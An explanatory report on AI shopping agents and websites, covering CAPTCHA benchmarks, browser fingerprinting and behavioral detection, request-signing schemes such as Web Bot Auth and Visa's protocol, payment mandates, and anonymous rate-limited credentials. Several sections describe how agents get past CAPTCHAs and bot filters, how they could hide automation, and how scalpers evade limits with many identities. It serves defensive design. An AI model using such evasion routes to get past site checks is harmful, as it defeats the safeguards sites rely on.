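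Scores varied widely between puzzles. Four of the eight models read distorted text perfectly, so the oldest kind of CAPTCHA no longer keeps them out. Clicking a series of icons in the right order was much harder, and even Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded only 55.5% of the time. Scores also fell when Song and colleagues surrounded the puzzle with distracting content, or checked whether the agent's actions were consistent with solving it.

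Strong models can still fail in odd ways. *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?* (Schneier, 2026) quotes an account of a Claude model so powerful that Anthropic restricts access to it. The model was asked to pick out the shape that did not match the others, but it kept going over the same images until the puzzle expired.

Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026), in *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, set up nine protected websites and sent six AI agents and several older kinds of bot to each. Two of the agents, OpenClaw and Claude for Chrome, got past every defense when they ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5. One brand of CAPTCHA stopped most of the other agents and all of the older bots. Some sites used proof of work, which makes the visitor's computer do a calculation before the page opens. It stopped the simplest scripts but none of the AI agents, because they use full browsers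 that do the calculation automatically.

A CAPTCHA can therefore still raise the cost of automation, but this deters bots only when each visit is worth little. Copying a million pages becomes expensive if a capable AI model has to solve a puzzle for every page. CAPTCHAs are weakest at the checkout for scarce goods, where shops need them most, because a scalper who expects to make $300 on a console will pay for the model or for a service that has low-paid workers solve CAPTCHAs for bots.

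### Telling agents apart in a real browser

Sites can also look for automation without setting a puzzle. They can check the browser version, the screen size, the installed fonts, the number of processor cores and the way the browser opens an encrypted connection. Together these details form a device fingerprint, which may be distinctive enough to recognize a particular computer or program.

Fayolle and colleagues found that the fingerprints identified even the agents that had passed every defense. A classifier that used only the network address was right 59.6% of the time. Adding encryption and browser details raised its accuracy to 99.3%. ChatGPT's agent, for example, always reported a screen of 1280 by 960 pixels, which no other visitor in the test had. Some agents offer a mode meant to hide automation, but it often made them easier to detect because the altered details were inconsistent.

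The weak point of the 99.3% result is that the human visits came from two Linux computers. The result shows only that the agents differ from one another and from those two machines. Real shoppers use millions of different devices, and some of their fingerprints will resemble an agent's.

*FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) had a better comparison group, 56 students who used their own computers to book a flight, shop and post in a forum on test websites. Seven AI agents did the same tasks. Browser fingerprints alone gave an F1 score of 0.82, where 1 means no missed or false identifications. Three of the agents had identical fingerprints when they ran on the same Mac, because an agent in a user's own browser largely takes on the fingerprint of that user's computer. A site that blocked that fingerprint might also block people who own the same kind of Mac.

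Behavior separated agents from people almost perfectly, with a score of 0.999. The agents' mouse pointers jumped straight to each button, while people's pointers traveled across the screen. Several agents filled in a whole text field at once, and those that typed left only a few thousandths of a second between keystrokes. Much the same signs exposed the Glider bot in World of Warcraft in 2009.

The behavioral score dropped to between 0.63 and 0.80 when Wang and colleagues tested the classifier on a task left out of its training. Adding the fingerprints brought it back above 0.93. With behavior alone, the classifier also needed about three minutes of browsing to reach its best accuracy, and most of the agents had finished the task by then. With fingerprints, one minute was enough, which would usually let a shop act before payment.

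Neither study could include Meta's Muse, which appeared months later, and the classifier that Wang and colleagues built cannot identify an agent it was not trained on. Operators could also make their agents' pointers move more like a person's, and they would have a reason to do so if sites began to block agents whose pointers jump. They have had little reason so far because ordinary defenses rarely stop their agents. When Wang and colleagues turned on Cloudflare's free tools for blocking AI bots, six of the seven agents still completed the tasks. The one that failed was Meta's Manus, which Cloudflare already listed as a known bot.

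### From signals to a risk score

Large sites usually combine many signs into a risk score, an estimate of how likely a visit is to be automated or abusive. Google's reCAPTCHA, for example, uses cursor movements, cookies and browsing behavior, and its newer version gives the site a score without showing the visitor a puzzle. The site might let low-risk visits through, ask for a code sent by text message when the risk is moderate, and refuse the riskiest visits.

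Where to draw these lines depends on what each mistake costs. Suppose a shop loses $15 of profit when it refuses an honest order and $60 when it accepts an abusive one. It should refuse an order only if the chance of abuse is above 20%. In the example with 30% honest agents, an order whose only warning sign is automation has a one-in-16 (about 6%) chance of being abusive. Accepting it costs the shop $3.75 on average and refusing it costs about $14, so the shop should accept automated orders unless something else about them looks wrong.

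A score that estimates only the chance of automation cannot support this decision, because it will rate a careful shopper's agent as high as a scalper's bot. Shops that buy a scoring service should ask what the score was trained to predict and whether the training examples of "bad" traffic included honest agents.

### What the checks cost honest visitors

CAPTCHAs are especially hard for some disabled people. A blind customer cannot pick out the odd shape in a picture, and one who is also deaf cannot use the usual alternative, a distorted recording. A person with a tremor may fail a puzzle that requires dragging a piece exactly into place. Newer systems avoid most puzzles, but Fayolle and colleagues note that researchers have raised accessibility and privacy concerns about these systems too.

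A less visible problem is that behavioral checks could mistake some customers for agents. A customer who uses a screen reader may move through a page by keyboard and never touch the mouse. Dictation software can enter a whole sentence at once, as some agents do. Wang and colleagues recruited only undergraduates and did not report results for people who use such tools, so their near-perfect score does not measure how often a site would misclassify these customers. Password managers also fill in fields instantly, so a crude rule against sudden text would catch many other people.

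For some disabled customers, an agent may be the easiest way to shop. A woman who can't use a cluttered checkout page with her screen reader could ask an agent to place the order. If the shop then requires a visual puzzle to prove that a person is present, she again faces a page she can't use. Shops that keep such puzzles should at least offer an alternative, such as a code sent to the customer's phone.

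These checks reduce every visitor's privacy, because a site has to examine all its visitors to find the few it wants to stop. A fingerprint can recognize a device even after its owner has deleted her cookies, and the same data can be used to track her for advertising. A person's typing rhythm can also help identify her. These methods are less intrusive than the Warden's search of a whole computer, but gamers installed the game themselves, while most shoppers don't know that a page is timing their keystrokes. A shop can limit the harm by collecting the measurements only at steps such as payment, where abuse is costly, and by deleting the raw data once it has calculated a bot score.

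Browser makers are looking for a less intrusive method. TechSpot's *Cloudflare teams up with Chrome, Edge, and Firefox to tackle bot traffic* (2026) reports that Cloudflare is developing a protocol with Mozilla, Google, Microsoft and Shopify to handle bots without CAPTCHAs. Better detection still would not tell a shop whose agent it had found. Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) points out that the server sees an intermediary and not the user behind it. A shop that wants to know who sent an agent therefore needs proof from the agent or its operator.

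## Getting agents to identify themselves and their users

Detecting automation cannot distinguish a Muse user from a scalper. Operators, card networks and security firms are therefore building ways for an agent to prove which company runs it and what its user has approved.

Agents can already identify themselves to sites, but the usual methods are weak. Every browser or program sends a user-agent string, a line of text that describes it, and anyone can copy a well-known agent's string. Sites also keep lists of the network addresses that operators use. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, point out that many operators rent their addresses from cloud companies, so an address may reveal little about who is using it.

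What a site needs to know depends on what the agent is doing. An airline that caps fare searches only has to recognize an agent when it returns. A shop taking payment needs evidence that the customer agreed to the purchase. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, stresses that these are separate matters. A site can know which software sent a request without knowing whether to allow it, and it can confirm that an agent has permission without learning who gave it.

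### One purchase, step by step

Suppose the woman who wants running shoes for under $120 sends Muse to a shop again, and this time Meta, the shop and her card company all support the new methods.

Before shopping starts, Meta creates two linked keys, which are long numbers. It keeps the private key secret and uses it to sign. It publishes the public key at a web address it controls so anyone can check its signatures.

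To sign its request for the shop's checkout page, Muse attaches three lines of text. One gives the web address of Meta's public key. Another lists the parts of the request that Muse has signed, the key it used, and when the signature takes effect and expires. The last is the signature itself, which Muse's software calculates from those parts and the private key.

The shop fetches the public key, or uses a copy it saved earlier, and checks that the signature matches. An impostor could give Meta's web address but couldn't produce a matching signature without Meta's private key. If the signature matches, the shop can apply its policy for Muse, such as skipping the CAPTCHA.

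Meta's signature does not show what the woman asked for, so the payment needs separate proof of her instructions. She approves a payment mandate, a signed record of what her agent may buy, and her phone signs it with her own key. The mandate allows one pair of a named model in size 8, for at most $120, with delivery by Friday. Muse finds the shoes for $109 with delivery on Thursday and sends the mandate with the order. The shop or the card company checks her signature and compares the order with her limits. It would refuse an order for two pairs, or for one pair at $125.

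### Web Bot Auth: recognizing the same agent again

The request-signing method is called Web Bot Auth. Meunier of Cloudflare and Major of Google are drafting it at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards. It builds on HTTP Message Signatures, a finished standard for signing parts of a web request. The September 2026 draft of Web Bot Auth may change.

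Sites recognize an agent by the web address where its operator publishes the keys. Because the address stays the same, the operator can replace the keys regularly without losing its record with each site. A site can rate-limit or block that address, much as it would a network address.

Meunier and Major write that a valid signature shows only that someone holding a key from a particular web address signed the covered parts of the request. It does not show who runs the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether anyone authorized the request. A scalper who registers a web domain for $10 can produce signatures as valid as Meta's. The shop needs to know more about the address, such as that it belongs to Meta or has sent 5,000 orders without a stolen card.

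The signature may also cover less of the request than a shop would expect. At a minimum, it covers the shop's domain and the address of the operator's keys. Anyone who obtained such a signature could reuse it on any page of that shop until it expired, and the draft recommends expiry within 24 hours. Agents can prevent reuse on other pages by also signing the exact page address. Even then, the signature doesn't cover the contents of the order form unless the agent adds a digest, a short code calculated from those contents. Without one, an intermediary could change an order from one pair of shoes to ten, and the signature would still pass. The draft makes the digest optional because most automated requests only fetch pages, but a shop has good reason to require it at checkout.

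If a thief steals an operator's private key, the operator can only remove the matching public key from its published list and wait for each site to refresh its saved copy. In the draft's example, sites may keep a copy for a day.

Identification is harder when one agent hands work to another. If Muse sent a second agent to compare prices, the shop might want to identify both. Web Bot Auth lets several agents sign one request, and one signature can cover another. These signatures are evidence that both agents contributed, but they do not prove that Muse gave the second agent permission to act.

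Adoption was uneven by late 2026. Meta had been signing some of Muse's requests since October. Browserbase, which supplies browsers for agents, had worked with Cloudflare on signed identities for its customers' agents. Arkose Labs found hardly any verified agents, but its figures end in September, before Muse began signing.

### Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol: vouching for the agent

A shop needs someone to vouch for an operator it doesn't know, and card networks have offered to do so. Visa and Cloudflare announced one such scheme, the Trusted Agent Protocol, in October 2025. VentureBeat reports that an agent must pass Visa's vetting for trust and reliability before it receives its own signing key. According to Visa's developer instructions, when the agent visits a shop, the shop rebuilds the signed text from the request and checks the signature with the agent's public key.

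According to Visa, the request also includes a statement that the agent is seeking details of a specific product or trying to buy it, and data showing whether the customer has an account or has dealt with the shop before. Payment details are optional, according to Help Net Security's *Visa’s Trusted Agent Protocol sets new standard for secure agentic transactions*. The shop could use this information to recognize the woman as a regular customer and give her a loyalty discount, even though she arrived through a browser in Meta's data center.

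The shop learns that Visa has approved the agent and that the agent's stated purpose is to buy these shoes. But the shop has no evidence beyond the agent's request that the woman wants them. Visa's vetting cannot rule out a mistake on a particular purchase.

Eco's *Visa Trusted Agent Protocol (TAP) Explained* names twelve launch partners, including Adyen, Stripe, Worldpay, Microsoft and Shopify. Most are payment companies, which could bring the protocol to many shops, but the list does not show how many orders anyone has verified. Lohe and Allen explain in *Securing agentic commerce* that Mastercard's rival system, Agent Pay, also uses Web Bot Auth to authenticate agents. American Express planned to use Web Bot Auth too, according to Cloudflare (2025). A shop that can check one network's signatures should therefore need little extra work to check another's.

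### Google's Agent Payments Protocol: recording what the user approved

Google's protocol, announced in September 2025, deals with the user's permission. The original version has three mandates. If the woman is present at checkout, she signs a cart mandate for the exact goods and price. If she wants Muse to buy while she is asleep, she first signs an intent mandate that limits what it may buy. The card network and her bank then receive a payment mandate showing that an agent took part and whether she was present.

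A cart mandate is better evidence than an intent mandate, because the user has seen the actual order. An intent mandate leaves room for interpretation. For example, she may ask for her "usual model" just after the maker has replaced it with a new version that fits differently. If the mandate names the new version and she approves it without noticing, it will accurately record a purchase she did not want. People who approve many such requests a week will probably stop reading them closely, as they have with cookie notices. Mandates will still be useful evidence in disputes, but they can't prove that the user understood the text, only that someone approved it with her key.

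A mandate should also name the agent that may use it. Otherwise, a thief who copied it could place the order through a different agent. *Authenticated Delegation for AI Agents* proposes a more general credential, a document signed by the user that identifies the AI system, lists what it may do and restricts where those permissions apply. Software then translates permissions written in ordinary language into precise, auditable rules. The translation can go wrong, so users would need to see the resulting rules as well as their own words.

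More than 60 organizations, including Mastercard, American Express and PayPal, backed Google's protocol at its launch. But an agent can present a mandate only at a checkout that can receive it, and a shop's ordinary order form has no field for one. In late November 2026, only about a fifth of agents' orders on Forter's network bypassed ordinary pages, so at most a fifth carried a mandate, and probably far fewer did.

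The standard that Meta, Walmart, Stripe and others began drafting in autumn 2026 could help, because Meta runs one of the agents that shop through ordinary web pages. The drafters have not settled the text, so it is unclear whether the standard will prove an operator's identity, a user's approval or neither. It is also too new to have a record of adoption.

### Cloudflare's argument for keeping the user in view

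On November 5, 2026, Cloudflare published a position paper, "Agents aren't humans (but they kinda are)", about agents that run on an operator's computers (for a detailed account, see Rijo, 2026, *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*). When Muse visits a shop, the shop sees Meta's computers instead of the woman's. VPNs, which hide a visitor's network address, create a similar problem, and sites have often blocked them and asked visitors to switch them off. Cloudflare argues that sites will lose this option once most traffic comes from agents. That may be a long way off, since agents are still a tiny part of traffic, and Cloudflare gives no date.

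Its proposed rule, the Intermediation Principle, is that the business relationship between user and site and everyone's security duties continue when an agent comes between them. The shop should be able to recognize the woman, serve her and hold her accountable as if she had visited in person. Cloudflare wants operators to be accountable too, because agents can work around the clock and in parallel, which no customer could do.

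The rule is easy to apply to some duties. The woman keeps her right to return the shoes, and she cannot escape a ban by sending Muse. The rule helps less with the disputes of autumn 2026, because the two sides disagree about what the relationship includes. Amazon could say it includes seeing advertisements, while Meta could say it includes the right to bring a helper.

Cloudflare also proposes four levels of user identity. Having levels makes sense because even a single shop needs to know more about a user at some steps than at others. It can show its prices to a stranger. It has to recognize a returning customer to honor a loyalty discount, but it doesn't need her legal name. It needs proof of her age to sell her wine. A site that demanded full identification at every step would collect a lot of personal data it didn't need.

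Cloudflare's Hashed User ID already lets sites act on a single user behind a shared agent (Lee, *Announcing Cloudflare Account Abuse Protection*). When someone logs in, Cloudflare uses a cryptographic function to turn the username into a string of characters. A username always produces the same string on one site but a different string on another, and Cloudflare does not store the username itself.

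If 10,000 of a shop's customers use Muse and one of them tests stolen cards, the shop can block that customer's Hashed User ID instead of blocking Muse and turning away the other 9,999. The shop could also close the customer's account, since it knows the username, but the Hashed User ID lets Cloudflare's filter stop the requests before they reach the shop. The method needs a login, so it cannot single out a guest at checkout, and a blocked customer can return with a new account.

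Cloudflare has also announced a Trusted Agent Delegation coalition to take these ideas to standards bodies, but it has not named the members. Whether Meta and OpenAI have joined matters a great deal, because the proposal depends on operators agreeing to pass on information about their users.

Cloudflare stands to gain from the problem it describes. It sells bot protection to sites, and the Hashed User ID is part of a fraud prevention product. In August it began offering agents wallets as well as identities, and Fortune (2026) quotes its view that every online interaction is "a chance for commerce". Cloudflare could therefore earn money from both the sites that check agents and the users who send them. That is a reason to be careful with its list of 14 problems, which describes sites as bearing nearly all the burden. Still, it is hard to block one bad user behind a shared agent.

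### What an honest agent gains

An agent that identifies itself is easier to block, as Ginzburg observed. Williams-Sonoma, for example, bans unapproved agents and also requires agents to identify themselves, so an unapproved agent that identifies itself reveals that it is breaking the ban. Perplexity refused to give Comet a user-agent string that would identify it on Amazon.

Suppose an operator sends its agents on 1,000 errands and earns $4 on each completed order. If 26% of the sites block agents that identify themselves, as in Ginzburg's scan, the operator loses 260 orders. If its agents hide instead and ordinary bot checks stop only 10% of them, it loses 100. Identifying its agents would then mean 160 fewer orders, or $640 less in earnings. But if the checks stop 30% of hidden agents, and sites that welcome agents let signed ones straight through, identifying them would mean 40 more orders.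 This calculation treats all sites as equally busy, but a block by Amazon alone could lose the operator more orders than blocks by hundreds of small shops.

Sites can therefore encourage honesty by getting better at catching agents that hide, or by rewarding those that don't. The simplest reward is to exempt signed agents from puzzles. At Walmart, for example, a signature could keep security checks from stopping Muse by mistake. Sites could also allow identified agents more searches per hour, or show them stock and delivery times in a format that software can read easily.

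Cloudflare says in *Unveiling good and bad behaviors on the Agentic Internet* that agents that declare their identity should face less friction on sites that want to allow their behavior. This is true, but an operator gains nothing by identifying its agent to a site that rejects every agent. A shop that wants to know which agents visit it has to admit at least some of them, on terms they can meet.

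If a shop instead treated every unsigned request as suspect, it would flag nearly all its human customers, because most people's browsers do not sign requests. Meunier and Major say that a missing signature gives a site no evidence about the visitor.

### Dropping a bad reputation by taking a new identity

Rewards for good behavior work only if an operator has something to lose when it behaves badly. Under Web Bot Auth, an operator can abandon a web address that sites distrust and publish new keys at another. Meunier and Major don't try to prevent this, because they designed the method for honest operators that want sites to recognize them.

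A dishonest operator can profit by starting over with a new domain if shops trust new agents as much as old ones. For example, if the operator makes $5,000 from a burst of orders with stolen cards before shops block it, and a new domain costs $10, it clears $4,990 each time and can do it again the next week.

Suppose that shops put new agents on probation for eight weeks, with only a few small orders a day. An established operator earns $1,000 a week in honest commissions and a new one earns $100. An established operator who starts again under a new identity therefore loses $900 a week for eight weeks, or $7,200, plus $10 for the domain. Cheating for $5,000 no longer pays, but it would if one burst of fraud brought in $10,000, so shops must also limit how much a trusted agent can take before anyone checks. In general, cheating and then taking a new identity pays when the gain is greater than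 the cost of the identity plus the income lost while the operator regains trust.

But probation costs every honest newcomer the same $7,200. Shops cannot exempt the honest ones, because on the first day they look the same as cheats using new names. A refundable deposit would be less wasteful, since honest newcomers would get their money back, but it would still favor companies with cash to spare, and someone would have to decide when an operator had forfeited it.

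Charging for each visit avoids some of these difficulties, because switching identities doesn't avoid the fee. *Cloudflare Gives AI Agents Wallets That Pay For What They Access* (Manic, 2026) reports that Cloudflare's August launch extended paid access from crawlers to any visitor and any resource. A fee of a few cents would make mass copying expensive without requiring anyone to track reputations, but it would not deter a fraudster who expects to make hundreds of dollars on an order.

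A company like Meta, by contrast, could hardly persuade shops that Muse had a new owner, although it could quickly change the address of its keys. Reputation therefore restrains large operators more than small ones, which gives shops a reason to prefer large operators even when a small operator's agent is just as honest.

### Who decides which agents to trust

Critics worry that identification will let a few large companies decide which agents can use the web. Agent Community's *Web Bot Auth, not for agents* supports signed requests but objects to how Cloudflare uses them. An operator must apply, meet Cloudflare's policies and send a minimum amount of traffic to gain the status that many sites trust, and it loses that status if its traffic stops. An agent built for 300 blind shoppers might never send enough traffic to qualify. Visa's vetting raises a similar concern, because Visa may have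 little interest in approving an agent that pays by bank transfer.

Defenders can answer that the method is open. Any operator can publish a key, and a site can check it without a prior agreement or Cloudflare's help. Another draft, IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), proposes a standard card on which an operator states its identity, purpose and how many requests it expects to send. Other organizations could use such cards to compile lists that compete with Cloudflare's.

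A small shop, though, will rarely compile its own list and will probably accept its security provider's default settings. For a large part of the web, that provider is Cloudflare. Some vetting is unavoidable, since a signature cannot show that an agent is honest. The objection is strongest against traffic minimums, which exclude agents for being small rather than for anything they have done. Security providers could replace these minimums with low starting limits that rise as an agent builds a good record.

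### What identification reveals about users

Flanagan worries mainly that sites will learn too much about the people behind agents. Someone who browses several airlines' sites reveals that she may be planning a trip. If she tells an agent to find a cheap flight that suits her medical condition and gets her to a job interview without her employer's knowledge, the instruction reveals far more. No single company needs all of this information, but companies might be able to piece it together if her agent carried the same identifier everywhere.

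Web Bot Auth avoids much of the privacy risk when the key belongs to a large operator. Muse has millions of users, so a signature from Meta reveals almost nothing about any one user. Meunier and Major warn against tying a key to a particular person, because sites could use it to track them. The Hashed User ID is also fairly safe because it differs from site to site.

Other designs do more to link a user's visits. Cloudflare offers individuals a permanent web address as an identity, which the user can assign to several agents. Fortune notes that she may remain pseudonymous, but using the same pseudonym at a pharmacy, a bank and a shoe shop still links her visits to all three. A separate pseudonym for each site would protect her better.

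Mandates can also reveal too much. If the shop sees that the woman will pay up to $120, it has a reason not to offer her the shoes for $95. Her card company could instead check the limit and tell the shop only that the order is within it.

Even under a careful system, a site that first asks visitors to prove they are not abusive could later ask for their age or country. Cloudflare has acknowledged that "what gets proven can expand", as PC Gamer's *'Increasingly the distinction between bots and humans is moot'* reports. Anonymous credentials, which prove that a person is within a limit without revealing who she is, would reduce the data each check collects but would not stop sites from adding checks.

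### Agents on the user's own computer

Operator signatures work poorly for agents that run on the user's machine, such as OpenClaw. Meta can guard Muse's private key because Muse runs on Meta's computers. If the maker of a local agent put the same private key in every copy, any user could extract it and sign anything in the maker's name. Giving each user a separate key would solve this, but the key would then identify the user to every site where the agent used it.

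Malware on the same computer as the agent is another problem. 1Password, which sells password management, warns that any program running under the user's account could pose as the user's agent unless the computer has extra protections. A site would receive a valid signature and could not tell which program had requested it.

A local agent may use the woman's own browser, home network address and long-standing account, so the shop can recognize her without an operator's help. She could also confirm the payment with a code sent to her phone. A shop that accepted only signed agents would turn her away even though it knew more about her than about most users of Muse. The shop can instead let her agent in and apply the same limits to her account as when she shops by hand.

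## Limiting how much each person can take

Sites set two kinds of limit. A rate limit caps how many requests one source can make in a set period, such as one fare search an hour. A purchase limit caps how many units one buyer can get, such as six tickets to a concert. To enforce either limit, a site has to decide which requests or orders come from the same person. Scalpers try to get around this by posing as many people, which computer scientists call a Sybil attack.

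### What a site can count

Sites have long counted requests by network address, because every request carries one, but bots get around this by using many addresses. Kern reports in *Captchas on Cloudflare-Proxied Sites*, a July 2025 exchange among network operators, that even treating 256 neighboring addresses as one source no longer helps, because bots arrive from all over a cloud company's network. Slowing down every visitor would lock out real customers.

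AI agents cause the opposite problem, because many customers can arrive from one address. Suppose a shop allows each address 10 requests a minute, and 5,000 Muse users reach it through one of Meta's servers. Each user gets about one request every eight hours. If the shop raises the limit to 50,000 a minute to give everyone 10, one scalper among them could make nearly all of those requests. Cloudflare's *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026) describes how a site can raise the limit like this for a VPN's address. The site has to guess how many people share the address, and the higher limit doesn't divide the requests among them.

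Limiting purchases per device works little better. Cloudflare's *Anonymous credentials* (2025) points out that agents on one operator's servers run the same software on the same kind of machine, so honest and malicious users look alike. A scalper can also get more allowances by renting new virtual machines by the hour. The limit would also be unfair to a couple who share a laptop, since they would have to share one allowance.

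Accounts separate users who share an IP address, and Cloudflare's hashed user IDs depend on them. But according to the same exchange on the NANOG mailing list, shop owners resist making customers log in before they fill a cart because they want to offer guest checkout. Accounts are also cheap to open in bulk.

Payment cards are harder to get in bulk than email addresses, though some banks let a customer generate extra card numbers. Agents could further weaken a limit per card if their operators paid shops with a new virtual card for each order. A limit per delivery address works fairly well for consoles, which have to be shipped. But a scalper can still use his friends' addresses, and a strict limit would treat a student residence with 300 rooms as one buyer. An address limit also can't cover electronic tickets, which need no delivery address.

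Checking a government identity document comes closest to enforcing a limit per person, but it takes time, turns away customers without the right papers, and leaves the shop with sensitive records to protect. Most shops would do better to combine weaker checks, so that a scalper needs a new phone number, payment card and address for each identity.

### When another identity pays for itself

A multiple-identity attack pays when

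units per identity × profit per unit > cost of another identity.

If a seller allows six tickets per person and a scalper makes $100 on each, another identity is worth $600 to him. The limit deters him only if an identity costs more than that.

Identities cost far less. Most platforms ask a new user to enter a code from a text message, and vendors sell these codes for use in creating fake accounts. The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index tracks their prices across more than 500 platforms. According to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*, the average price of a code over the year to July 2025 was $0.26 in the United States and $0.10 in the United Kingdom. In Japan, where SIM cards cost more and buyers must show photo ID, it was $4.93, which is still less than 1% of $600.

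The codes do not always work. When the researchers tried to verify fake US Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one big vendor and over 90% with another. If a scalper had to pay for every failure, a 21% success rate would raise the price of verifying a US account from $0.26 to about $1.24.

One US ticket broker allegedly used 49 accounts for a single concert. A usable account costs more than its phone check, since the scalper also needs a card that the seller has not seen before and perhaps some purchase history. If each account cost $20 in total, a scalper could spend $2,000 on 100 accounts, buy 600 tickets and make $58,000 after that expense. If the seller cut the limit to two tickets, the scalper would need 300 accounts to buy the same 600 tickets and would still make $54,000, but a family of four could no longer buy its seats in one order.

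The seller can also look for linked accounts and cancel their orders. If it refunds them, the scalper loses only the $20 he spent on each canceled identity. The seller would have to catch more than 29 of every 30 identities to make the attack unprofitable. Making resale less profitable would help more, because it reduces what every identity is worth to the scalper.

Cheap identities are less of a problem for rate limits because each page request is worth so little. Suppose a copied page is worth a hundredth of a cent to a scraper, and each identity may view 100 pages an hour. The scraper earns one cent an hour from each identity, so it takes 26 hours to recover the cost of a 26-cent phone check. A site that cuts off scrapers within a day would make them lose money.

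Raising the price of identities would burden honest newcomers, as would probation for new agents. Mozilla's *PACT anonymous credentials for the web* (2026) therefore suggests relying on scarce things people already have, such as a paid subscription or a long-standing account. An honest customer who already has a $10 subscription pays nothing extra, but an attacker has to buy one for each identity. That might stop a scraper, but not a scalper who expects to make $600.

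### How a site can count uses without tracking people

A site that counts a person's visits usually ends up with a record of them. Anonymous credentials avoid this by proving only that their holder is within the limit. *Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials Cryptography*, a draft for the IETF by Yun, Wood and Faz-Hernandez (2026), describes one design, the Anonymous Rate-Limited Credential (ARC).

Suppose a ticket seller uses ARC to let each Muse user buy six tickets to a concert. When a user logs in, Meta vouches to the seller, without giving her name, that the request comes from a user who does not yet have a credential.

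Her agent then picks a large random number as her secret and disguises it with a second random number, a step called blinding. The seller stamps the disguised number with its private key without seeing the secret. The agent removes the disguise, which leaves the secret with the seller's stamp on it. The seller can later check that the stamp is its own, but it cannot tell which customer received it.

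To buy a ticket, the agent sends a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing the facts behind it. The proof shows that the seller stamped the secret, and that this is use number 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5. The agent also sends a tag, calculated as

tag = T ÷ (m + i),

where m is the secret, i is the number of the use, and T is a value that anyone can work out from the name of the concert. The division takes place on an elliptic curve, where nobody knows a practical way to work backward from the tag to m. The six uses produce six different tags, and the seller cannot tell that they belong together.

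The seller keeps a list of the tags it has received. For a seventh ticket, the agent would have to use the number 6, which the proof does not allow, or reuse an earlier number, which would produce a tag already on the list. Either way, the seller refuses the order. A repeated tag shows that two requests came from the same credential, but not who holds it. T is different for another concert, so she can use the same credential six more times there.

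*Privacy Pass Issuance Protocol for Anonymous Credit Tokens* (Schlesinger and Meunier, 2026) proposes a design that works more like a prepaid card. The user starts with six credits. When her agent spends one, the old credential becomes invalid and the seller sends back a new one worth five. If someone copies the credential, only the first copy to reach the seller works. The seller can also cut off an abusive user by not sending a new credential, which ARC does not allow. But an honest customer has no cryptographic remedy if a seller wrongly keeps her remaining credits.

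These calculations take too little computing time to matter much for purchases. In Cloudflare's tests, a server took 1.35 milliseconds to issue an ARC credential good for 1,000 uses, about one-seventieth of the time it took to issue 1,000 single-use tokens. Checking each use took 0.74 milliseconds, 13 times as long as checking a single-use token, so ARC took more computing time overall. Checking 100,000 ticket orders would take 74 seconds of computing, which a ticket seller could easily handle. The time could matter more to a site that checks every page request. The tests predate the March 2026 draft, which added the proof that the use number is within the limit, so the calculations probably take longer now.

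A bigger restriction is that only a site with the private key used to issue a credential can check it. Cloudflare could issue credentials for all the sites behind its network, but a shop outside that network could not check them.

Anonymous credentials also hide little at checkout, where the seller usually learns the buyer's name and card number anyway. Because Muse runs on Meta's computers, Meta would know about the purchase too. The credentials are more useful while an agent is searching or waiting in a queue. They could also help several shops enforce a shared limit. For example, a console maker could issue the credentials itself and allow each person one console across ten retailers, without the retailers pooling their customer lists.

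These designs are still at an early stage. Schlesinger reported in *Anonymous Credit Tokens*, a set of slides for an IETF meeting, that Cloudflare and Google were exploring the prepaid design to limit AI agents. IETF drafts lapse after six months unless someone renews them, and the March version of ARC lapsed in September 2026.

### Testing Cloudflare's "pick two"

In April 2026, Cloudflare argued that a system for limiting access can have only two of three properties: it can be decentralized (no single gatekeeper decides who takes part), anonymous, or accountable (people who abuse it face consequences).

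Most of the web is decentralized and anonymous, and a blocked visitor can come back under a new account. Logging in through another company's account makes people accountable, but that company learns which sites they visit. Cloudflare writes that no widely deployed system makes people both anonymous and accountable, and that such a system would probably require an organization to set and enforce rules.

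Apple's Private Access Tokens let an Apple device show a site that it is within a limit, without linking its visits. But they depend on the manufacturer to confirm that the device runs approved software, so the system is not decentralized.

Mozilla's design for PACT (Private Access Control Tokens), its joint protocol with Cloudflare, is a harder test because it aims for all three. Any site that knows its users, such as a newspaper with subscribers, can vouch for them as an "Anchor". When a user visits a shop, her browser exchanges the voucher for a credential from the shop's "Moderator", which may be the shop itself. The Moderator learns that one of the Anchors it trusts has vouched for her, but not which one. It can then raise her allowance if she behaves well and lower it if she does not.

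Hiding the Anchor protects the user's privacy but weakens the limit. Suppose one Anchor vouches only for people who have paid for a $50 subscription, and another vouches for anyone with a 26-cent phone code. The Moderator cannot tell which Anchor vouched for someone, so it has to give both groups the same starting allowance, and Mozilla accepts that the Moderator must set this allowance for the weakest Anchor. Scalpers would all use the 26-cent one. Someone with accounts at several Anchors could apparently also collect several credentials, so the limit restrains each person less as a shop accepts more independent Anchors.

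Mozilla's remedy is to measure how much abuse comes through each Anchor, using encrypted totals that reveal nothing about individuals. A shop could then stop trusting the worst Anchors. This may work well for ordinary browsing, where new visitors can start with a small allowance and earn more, but it works badly for a ten-minute ticket sale. A scalper needs only the starting allowance of six tickets, and the seller learns which Anchor was weak only after the tickets have sold.

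Cloudflare's "pick two" rule is therefore too strong. Cloudflare does not prove that the three properties cannot coexist, and its post ends by calling for a system that has all three. But Mozilla's design shows that the properties are in tension, most sharply in sales of scarce goods. There is no evidence yet from real use. PACT was still not live at the end of July 2026, according to *Cloudflare's PACT Is Not Live Yet* (Manic, 2026).

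### One credential per person

The cryptography prevents anyone from using a credential more than six times, but it cannot stop someone from obtaining 100 credentials. In a companion draft, *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocol for Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials* (2026), Yun and colleagues leave who qualifies for a credential out of scope. A scalper with 100 credentials could buy 600 tickets without breaking any rule the software checks. Anonymity would help him, because the seller could not tell from the credentials that the orders were connected.

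*Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) acknowledges both problems. Under its proposal, a bot registers once with an organization that checks it, and can then get one ARC credential per site in each period. If registration is cheap, the bot can register several times. The paper mentions a $100 fee as one possible condition for registering. That is well below the $600 an identity is worth in the ticket example, and the scalper would not have to pay it again for each sale, so one registration used for ten concerts would cost him $10 per concert.

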